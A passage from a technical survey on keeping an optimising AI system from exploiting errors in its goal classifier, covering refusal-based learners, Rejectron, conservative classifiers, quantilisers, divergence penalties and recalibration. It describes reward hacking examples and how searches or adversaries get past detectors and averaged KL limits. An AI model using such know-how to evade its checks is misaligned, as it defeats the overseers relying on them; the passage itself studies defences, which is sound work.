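With a million candidates, a learner that is allowed no mistakes could need to refuse 999,999 times. Allowing one mistake reduces this to about 1,400 with a slightly improved version of the method, and allowing two reduces it to 300.

How much harm a mistake does depends on whether the learner wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects an input. If exactly one combination of features makes a good burrito, the learner can reject everything until somebody points out the good one. It makes one harmless mistake and never has to refuse to classify a burrito. If exactly one combination is poisonous, the learner can avoid refusing only by accepting everything until it has accepted the poisonous one. The two problems are equally hard if all mistakes count the same.

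A learner that tolerates misses can sometimes avoid both false acceptances and a huge number of refusals. Suppose a burrito is good if it meets certain conditions from a list of 40, but the learner doesn't know which ones matter. It can start by requiring all of them and drop a condition whenever a good burrito fails to meet it. According to the general result that Li, Littman and Walsh cite, this learner makes at most 41 mistakes. All of them are misses. A learner allowed neither kind of mistake could need around a million refusals. But someone has to notice when the learner rejects a good burrito, which may mean checking many bad ones.

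Active learning is meant to settle such questions before the system acts. The learner looks for an input that splits the candidates about evenly and asks a person for the label. Each answer halves the list, so 20 questions are enough for a million candidates. But sometimes no question divides the list evenly. Suppose one candidate rule is right about every burrito, and each of the others is wrong about a single, different burrito. A question about one burrito can eliminate only one wrong candidate. Such lists arise if the candidates include every possible program, since a program can always contain one extra exception. A preference for simple rules might help, but it would have to favour the right rule over a version with one more poison.

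*Reliable prediction* warns that an active learner may query people about "weird" cases that teach it little, and mentions the option of querying them only about realistic ones. For a goal classifier, this restriction could leave out the odd burritos that an optimiser would find.

### Test inputs that an adversary chose

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow arbitrary test inputs but avoid the enormous number of refusals by looking at many inputs together. The learner first trains on labelled examples. An adversary who knows the training data, the trained classifier and the learning algorithm then chooses a batch of test inputs. The learner sees the unlabelled batch before deciding which inputs to refuse.

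Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Find a rule h that fits all the training examples.
2. Look for another rule in the same family that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch, counting only inputs not yet refused.
3. Refuse the inputs on which the two rules disagree, and repeat until no such rule exists.

The correct rule belongs to the family and fits the training data, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the algorithm could choose the correct rule in step 2 and continue. When it stops, h is therefore wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch, whatever inputs the adversary chose.

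This requires the correct rule to come from a known family with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way (2 for intervals on a line). The correct labels must also stay the same between training and testing. These assumptions rule out the earlier example of two worlds that differ only in an unseen region, unless the family contains a rule for each world. If it does, and the optimiser fills the batch with inputs from that region, the algorithm refuses most of them.

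With n training examples, n test inputs and a VC dimension of V, the errors on the batch and the refusals on ordinary inputs are both at most

√[2V × log₂(2n) ÷ n] + log₂(1/δ) ÷ n.

With V = 10 and δ = 5%, the bound is 17% for 10,000 examples and 2% for a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some families need about this much data, so halving the bound can take roughly four times as many examples. If the user wants errors on at most 0.1% of the batch, the theorem guarantees only that an algorithm given a million examples will refuse at most 42% of ordinary inputs.

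The algorithm can refuse every input that the adversary has changed. If an optimiser makes some good burritos ten times as common as they were in training, the algorithm may refuse them up to ten times as often as it refuses ordinary inputs. This follows from applying the same density-ratio bound to refusals.

The limit also applies to the batch as a whole, not to each input. In a batch of a million burritos, a 2% limit allows 20,000 errors, so an adversary who adds one poisoned burrito to 999,999 ordinary ones may get it accepted. The method can stop an optimiser from exploiting the same mistake on a large scale, but a user who can't tolerate a single poisoning needs something stronger.

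### Inputs that move in order to be accepted

An optimiser's changes can be improvements. A student who studies to pass an exam changes the examiner's input, but may also become better qualified. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) studies this kind of change. Each agent starts at a point x and can move to certain other points. If the published classifier rejects x but accepts a point within reach, the agent moves there. Accepting an agent counts as an error only if the agent is a failure at its new position.

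Sharma and Sun explain the idea with a hiring test. Suppose applicants need a score of 60 to do the job well, and anyone can gain up to 10 points by studying. If the employer sets the cutoff at 55, somebody with 50 points can study just enough to pass and still be unqualified. At 65, everyone who passes is qualified, and an applicant with 60 points needs to gain only 5 more. A cutoff of 75 would exclude some qualified people, because an applicant with 60 points could reach only 70.

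More generally, if every accepted point is a true success, an input that moves to an accepted point becomes a success. Rejecting many successes then does little harm, provided they can reach an accepted point. Sharma and Sun don't count the effort of moving as an error, though a user might.

They also consider a learner that must choose its classifier from a given family containing the correct rule, and identify when it can succeed whatever movements are possible. The family must have a finite VC dimension. It must also contain, for every set of labelled examples that includes at least one failure, a smallest rule that fits them, meaning one whose accepted region lies inside that of every other rule that fits. The learner chooses this smallest rule, which accepts only true successes because its accepted region lies inside the correct rule's.

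This is a precise version of the conservative concept for certain families of rules. It doesn't need a measure of volume, because one of the regions that fit the examples lies inside all the others. In Yudkowsky's example, if the family is ranges of odd numbers, the smallest range that fits is 3 to 19. The learner accepts nothing wrongly if the user's category is some range of odd numbers, but if the user meant primes, it wrongly accepts 9 and 15.

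A learner can fail badly when its family has no smallest rule. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the successes run from 1/4 to 3/4 except for one unknown value, b. A random sample has no chance of containing b, so the learner can't locate the gap. If it puts the gap in the wrong place, it accepts b, but its false-acceptance rate on random inputs is still zero. Once inputs can move by up to 1/2, however, all those below 1/4 or all those above 3/4 can move to b, so at least a quarter of all inputs may become accepted failures.

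The learner can avoid this problem by accepting fewer inputs than any rule in the family does. One method accepts only the exact successes in its training data, like the rule that accepted only 3, 5, 13 and 19. Sharma and Sun prove that this can work if nearly every success is within reach of a known one. With evenly spread data in ten dimensions, halving that reach multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly 1,000. In MIRI's screwdriver example, the system can't copy any known screwdriver exactly, so it can't reach any accepted outcome.

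Learning while the agents respond is harder still. Suppose an agent can move to any of ten positions, one of which is bad, and each of ten candidate rules rejects a different position. A majority vote accepts all ten, so the agent may move to the bad one every time. If the learner then sees only the correct label of the agent's starting point, on which all the candidates agree, it can't eliminate any of them and repeats the mistake forever. Sharma and Sun's alternative accepts a position only if at least 10 in 11 of the candidates accept it, and uses its mistakes to eliminate rules that accept the same positions. In this example, it makes at most 25 mistakes.

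These benefits do not carry over to agents that only appear to improve. In strategic classification, an agent changes its measurements while its true quality stays the same, as when an applicant pays somebody else to sit the test. If every failure can imitate any input, a classifier that accepts even one input accepts every failure. Greater reach helps agents that truly improve get to a known success, but it also gives impostors more successes to copy.

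Which case applies depends on what the classifier measures. If its input is a complete and accurate description of a burrito, the robot can change the description only by changing the burrito. But the robot can make a poisoned burrito look exactly like a known good one in a photograph, and then even a classifier that accepts only memorised photographs will accept it. The block moved to where it only appeared to be in the slot is an example of this.

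### Can a search get past the detector?

A builder might add a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs and accept an outcome only if the classifier approves it and the detector classes it as familiar. Together, the two form a single classifier with a smaller accepted region, and an optimiser can still search for failures that pass both. Suppose the classifier accepts 1% of failures and the detector lets through 5% of those. The search then needs about 6,000 independently drawn failures, instead of 300, for a 95% chance of finding one that passes, which is little extra work for a computer.

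The evidence on detectors supports this objection. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner got past all ten of the proposed detectors of adversarial images they examined. Goldwasser and colleagues also tested SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training which inputs to refuse, on handwritten letters after training it only on lower-case ones. When half of the test letters were capitals, it refused 46% of the inputs and made errors on only 0.8% of the rest. For another test, an adversary found one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. SelectiveNet accepted many of these copies, and its error rate on this test set was 77%.

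Rejectron avoids this weakness by choosing its refusals after the adversary has chosen the inputs. Its guarantee covers all batches at once, so it holds even if the adversary knows exactly how the algorithm will respond to any batch. A simpler version trains a second classifier to distinguish the test batch from the training data and refuses whatever clearly comes from the test batch. In the same experiment, thousands of near-identical letters were easy to spot as a group, and this version kept both errors and refusals of ordinary letters low. Although its weak point is the forecast, the abstention rule based on p_train and p_test has a similar advantage, because an optimiser that concentrates on one mistake makes the system refuse it more often.

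A system can also do without a separate detector. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020) describes an agent, designed with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, that can act or defer to a human mentor. The agent considers its most probable models of the world, adding models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level β. It judges each plan by the worst result any of these models predicts. In a new situation, some of them usually predict something bad, so the agent tends to defer.

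For any event whose definition is below a chosen level of computational complexity, the designers can set β high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never causes the event unless it has happened before. They don't have to define the event, such as "everyone is probably about to be dead", but they must be able to put an upper limit on its complexity. The guarantee assumes that one of the world models the agent considers is correct, much as a "knows what it knows" learner needs the correct rule on its list.

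The agent asks for help less often over time, and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. But building it would take far too much computation, and approximations might lose the guarantee. A β high enough to be safe might also leave the agent unable to do much better than a person. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, adds that such an agent might always defer to its mentor, making it safe but useless.

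## Guarantees for a known shift or a limited search

A builder can also keep a numerical limit on false acceptances without refusing suspicious inputs one at a time. The builder can recalibrate the classifier for the failures that the search produces, or restrict the search so that no failure becomes much more common than it was in calibration.

### A few failures from a new source

In the example with two bell curves, a threshold of 1.645 accepts 5% of failures. If another kitchen's failures have a mean of 0.5 instead of 0, the same threshold accepts 12.6% of them. With a mean of 1, it accepts 26%.

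*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where a builder has many labelled examples from an old source and only a few from a new one. A classifier that meets the limit on the old failures may exceed it on the new ones, and nobody knows in advance how much stricter the old limit should be. The paper's method has two stages.

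1. Keep the classifiers that stay within the limit on the sample of new failures, give or take a margin for sampling error, and that miss nearly as few new successes as possible. Then find the lowest limit on the old failures, but no lower than α, that at least one of these classifiers meets. Discard the classifiers that exceed it.
2. If some remaining classifier is close to the best on both the old and the new successes, choose it. Otherwise, choose the one that misses the fewest new successes.

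Suppose the new failures have mean 0, α is 5%, and the sample is too small to choose between thresholds from 1.4 to 1.9. The true rate of false acceptance for new failures is 8.1% at 1.4 and 2.9% at 1.9. If the old failures have mean 0.5, the rate for them falls from 18% to 8.1% over the same range, so the first stage keeps only thresholds close to 1.9. If the old failures have mean −0.5, every threshold in the range accepts fewer than 5% of them, so the old failures don't narrow the range. Old failures are useful here when they are harder to tell from successes than the new ones are.

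The theorem measures errors with a smoother loss function, as Rigollet and Tong did. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the error on new failures is at most

α + 2C/√n,

where n is the number of new failures and C depends on δ, the loss function and the family of classifiers. The limit can be lower if a small error on the old failures implies a small error on the new ones. Misses have a similar bound, so an unrelated old source does little harm.

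Kalan and colleagues tested the method on detecting heavy rain, with old and new data from different places. They set α at 10%, used 40 new examples of each class and between 50 and 950 old ones, and ran each setting ten times. On one data set, the method kept the error close to 10%, while a network trained only on the new data exceeded the limit by more. On another, where the old data were misleading, the method did about as well as a network trained only on the new data.

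These samples are far too small for the theorem, which requires C/√n to be at most 7α/16. For an α of 10% and a probability of 95%, that takes more than 21,000 new failures even on the most favourable assumptions. A builder with 40 new failures could instead train on the old data and use all 40 in the umbrella algorithm, which needs only 29. The threshold would be the highest of the 40 scores, so the average false-acceptance rate would be 2.4%, and the classifier would reject more successes than the 10% limit requires.

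Both methods need labelled failures from the new source. If that source is an optimiser, someone has to let it search, preferably in simulation, and then recognise its failures.

### Weighting the old failures

If the builder knows how the distribution has changed, the old labels may be enough to estimate the new false-acceptance rate. Suppose a calibration set contains 900 cold burritos and 100 undercooked ones, and the classifier accepts 9 of the cold and 10 of the undercooked. Its measured false-acceptance rate is 1.9%. If half of the robot's failures are undercooked, each undercooked burrito should count five times and each cold one 0.56 times, which gives a weighted rate of 5.5%.

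Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, built this weighting into conformal prediction. Let w(x) be the density ratio between the new distribution and the old one. Applied to a goal classifier, the method accepts x only if

[w(x) + total weight of calibration failures that score at least as high as x] ÷ [w(x) + total weight of all calibration failures] ≤ α.

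If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal ranking. The new input's own weight appears in both totals, so the classifier rejects any input that the search has made common enough, whatever its score. With 1,000 calibration failures of average weight 1 and α at 1%, it rejects every input with a weight above about 10.

In an experiment on the noise of aircraft wings, Tibshirani and colleagues built prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the intervals contained it 90.2% of the time on average when there was no shift. The average fell to 82.2% when they made some kinds of wing measurement more common in the test data. Using the true weights for this shift brought it back to 90.8%, although results varied more between splits.

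They varied more because a few heavily weighted examples did most of the work. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

For the earlier best-of-100 search in which every proposal is a failure, this reduces 1,000 calibration failures to about 20.

The builder doesn't need to know which new inputs are failures if each input is as likely to be a failure as before. The weight then depends only on how often the search produces the input. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) shows that under this condition the best ranking of inputs stays the same, so only the threshold has to change. Its method selects drug candidates and limits the share of failures among them, which is closer to what the user of a searching system wants to know.

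However, like the density-ratio bound, the method can't handle outcomes that had no chance of appearing in the calibration data. Its guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies guarantees that hold with probability 1 − δ, but it too assumes the builder knows the density ratio.

### When the model guides the search

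Ordinary weighting assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on the labelled data, which is false when a model trained on those data guides the search. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends weighting to such searches. For each labelled example, its method calculates how likely the search would have been to propose that example if the model had been trained on the new design and all the other examples. This can require training a separate model for every example.

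A builder with plenty of data can avoid that work by keeping a separate calibration set, because the ordinary weights are valid once the trained model is fixed. But if a robot searches until the classifier accepts something, the robot's choice depends on the threshold and therefore on the calibration set, so the ordinary weights are no longer valid.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested their method on protein design. The search favoured proteins with high predicted brightness, and a parameter called the inverse temperature controlled how strongly. They had measurements for all 8,192 possible proteins, so they could check each prediction. The method's intervals contained the true brightness about 90% of the time, as intended, but when there was little training data and the search strongly favoured high predictions, many intervals covered the whole range of possible values.

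A second experiment involved designing proteins for the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with 10,000 calibration examples. Coverage again stayed close to 90% at every setting. Almost none of the prediction sets were infinite up to an inverse temperature of 4, but more than 17% were at 7. The guarantee held because the method gave infinite sets, which are uninformative, for designs too far from its data.

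A cautious designer could use such intervals for pessimistic selection, which judges each proposal by the lower end of its interval. For one colour of fluorescence, searching harder kept raising the predicted brightness, but beyond an inverse temperature of 2, fewer designs had an interval entirely above the brightness of an existing protein. Still, choosing the proposal with the best lower end favours intervals that happen to be wrong. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Policy Control* that using such intervals to choose what to deploy invalidates their guarantee.

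All these methods require the probability of each proposal under the search. Fannjiang and colleagues note that designers often know it, since they wrote the search procedure, or can estimate it by running the procedure many times. According to *Is novelty predictable?* (2023), many design algorithms and training sets have no explicit formula for these probabilities, but a builder can train a second classifier to distinguish proposals from training inputs and calculate the ratio of the two probabilities from its output. *ConfHit* (2026), a method for generating drug molecules, reduces each molecule to four numbers and estimates densities from those. If a builder did this with burritos and the four numbers didn't reflect poison, the guarantee wouldn't cover poisoning, as with the abstention rule.

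### Choosing at random from the top

The builder can limit how far the search is able to move instead of measuring how far it has moved. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design for this called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A system that maximises profit may choose a plan that causes a crash, however unusual that plan is. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of plans that the user trusts, ranks them by expected success, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

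If p(x) is the probability of plan x in the base distribution, a quantiliser picks x with probability p(x)/q if it is in the top fraction, and never otherwise. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as common. By the earlier density-ratio bound,

probability of delivering an accepted failure ≤ α/q,

as long as the failures in the base distribution resemble those used for calibration. With α at 10⁻⁴ and q at 0.01, the limit is 1%. Calibrating for that α, with δ at 5%, takes about 30,000 labelled failures.

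Best-of-100 has the same bound, but 37% of the time none of its proposals is in the top 1%, whereas a quantiliser always picks from there. A quantiliser can also consider more proposals without weakening its bound. It could draw a million and choose at random among the best 10,000, but the bound for best-of-a-million would be useless.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to a robot whose reward signal is wrong in a few places, such as a shower where the readings are too high. An ordinary agent that finds the shower stays there. A quantilising agent picks at random among the places with high readings, so if 99 of 100 readings are accurate and the other is the shower's, it ends up in the shower 1% of the time.

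Taylor and colleagues explain that quantilising is the best strategy under the pessimistic assumption that the unknown harm could be distributed in the least convenient way that still makes an average plan fairly safe. They see choosing the base distribution as the main problem. A random plan from that distribution must be safe, and a random plan from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task.

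The same calculation also limits successes: if a share π of base plans succeed, a quantiliser succeeds with probability at most π/q. Suppose 1 proposal in 10,000 is a good burrito. With q at 1%, the robot makes a good one at most 1% of the time. To succeed more often, it needs a q close to 1 in 10,000, but then an α of 10⁻⁴ no longer limits the risk of failure. Keeping that risk at 1% with such a q would require an α of one in a million and about 3 million labelled failures. The method therefore works well only when accepted failures are much rarer in the base distribution than successes.

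Imitating people is an obvious way to get a base distribution, but people make mistakes, and a q of 1% can make a rare mistake 100 times as common. The limit also applies to each choice separately, so the risk adds up over many burritos. If a plan has three steps and the robot quantilises each step with a q of 1%, the whole plan can become a million times as common, so quantilising over complete plans is safer.

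### Letting the data set the cap

Prinster and colleagues let the builder name an acceptable level of risk and calculate the cap from data. They start with a safe policy, π₀, whose risk is already within the limit, and an optimised policy, π₁, whose risk nobody knows. They combine them into a new policy that chooses action a with probability proportional to

min[π₁(a), β × π₀(a)].

As β goes from very small to very large, the combined policy changes from the safe policy to the optimised one. The method raises β in steps. At each step, it weights the safe policy's labelled outcomes to estimate the combined policy's risk, and adds an allowance for an unseen outcome. It stops before the estimate exceeds the limit.

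Under the theorem, the risk can exceed the limit by a small amount that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one data point were different. If the limit is 5% and β changes by 2% on average, the risk is at most 5% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.9%. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and situations, and it assumes exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues had to approximate in practice.

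They tested the method on an artificial version of molecule design, in which a small language model proposed sequences and many sequences were invalid. Without a limit on the share of invalid proposals, it soon rose above 80%. With a limit, the method kept the share near the chosen level. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer trials. So restricting a search doesn't always reduce capability, although a user worried about poison would need a limit much lower than 60%.

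### Penalties on drifting away

Developers of language models more often use a penalty than a cap. During training, the model loses reward as its outputs move away from those of a base model. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the optimised distribution, of the logarithm of the density ratio between the optimised and base models. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence, χ², which averages the ratio itself over the same distribution and subtracts 1.

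A quantiliser with a q of 1% has a largest density ratio of 100, a χ² divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6. If accepted failures made up 1 in 10,000 base outputs and only one of these numbers limited an optimiser, the worst case would differ greatly depending on which number it was.

| Limit on the optimiser | Highest possible probability of an accepted failure |
|---|---|
| Largest density ratio of 100 | 1% |
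| χ² divergence of 99 | 10% |
| KL divergence of 4.6 | 57% |

An optimiser can satisfy a limit on an average by staying close to the base distribution most of the time and making a few rare outcomes far more common. This adds little to the KL divergence, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio rather than the ratio itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related result for rewards. They consider a proxy reward that has a correlation of r with the true reward under the base policy. If G is the gain in the proxy over the base policy, measured in standard deviations, then

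gain in true reward ≥ [G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] ÷ r,

also in standard deviations. Take a quantiliser with a q of 1% and a proxy that follows a bell curve, so that G is about 2.67. With a correlation of 0.99, the true reward rises by at least 1.3 standard deviations. With 0.9, the formula allows it to fall by 1.9. A proxy that seems very good on ordinary behaviour may therefore still be too poor for a fairly mild search. The result also concerns only the average reward.

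What the penalty compares also matters. Most penalties compare the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked very similar to the base policy by this measure, but over time it moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Higher numbers in the table are better.

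| Training method | Diabetes treatment (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | Not tested |

In the traffic simulation, the policy without a penalty raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which left the cars there waiting indefinitely. The χ² penalty prevented most of the damage and still allowed a real improvement. But the figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, and finding it required knowing the true reward, which a builder normally wouldn't. The method also estimates the divergence with another neural network, whose estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. For the chatbot, the two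 kinds of comparison are equivalent, so the small improvement there comes from replacing KL with χ².

### When the optimiser adapts

After a builder recalibrates, the robot may search for failures that pass the new threshold. The latest calibration set then no longer represents the robot's failures. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls a similar difficulty in designing self-driving systems a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A vehicle learns how much distance to keep from a pedestrian and changes its route. The pedestrian reacts to the new route, so the distance may no longer be right. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes the same loop for a controller that first collects data without a safety margin and then adds one.

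The builder can collect new failures after every change and divide δ among the rounds, as with several models. With α at 5% and ten rounds, each round needs at least 104 labelled failures. The robot must also stay the same between calibration and use.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) avoids the gap between rounds by adding an offset to the old threshold. If the old threshold was 0.90 and the builder can prove that an update raises the score of the robot's outcome by at most 0.03 from any starting situation, a threshold of 0.93 preserves the guarantee for the next round. This method suits a controller that changes gradually. A robot that switches from cold burritos with a score of 0.10 to poisoned ones with a score of 0.99 would need an offset of 0.89, which would raise the threshold to 1.79 and make the classifier reject everything.

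Some methods of repeated recalibration have weaker guarantees than they seem to. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one existing method is proven only to settle eventually, with no guarantee after each update, and that another limits only the long-run average error. A classifier could meet a long-run limit of 1% by accepting every failure in the first ten rounds and none in the next 990.

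A cap on the density ratio doesn't have this problem, because the bound holds for every optimiser that stays within the cap. But the base distribution must stay the same. If a developer trains a new base model on a quantiliser's outputs and then quantilises again, two rounds with a q of 1% can make a failure 10,000 times as common as at the start. With α at 10⁻⁴, the limit on accepted failures is 1% after one round and 100% after two. Prinster and colleagues avoid this by comparing every new policy with the original safe one.
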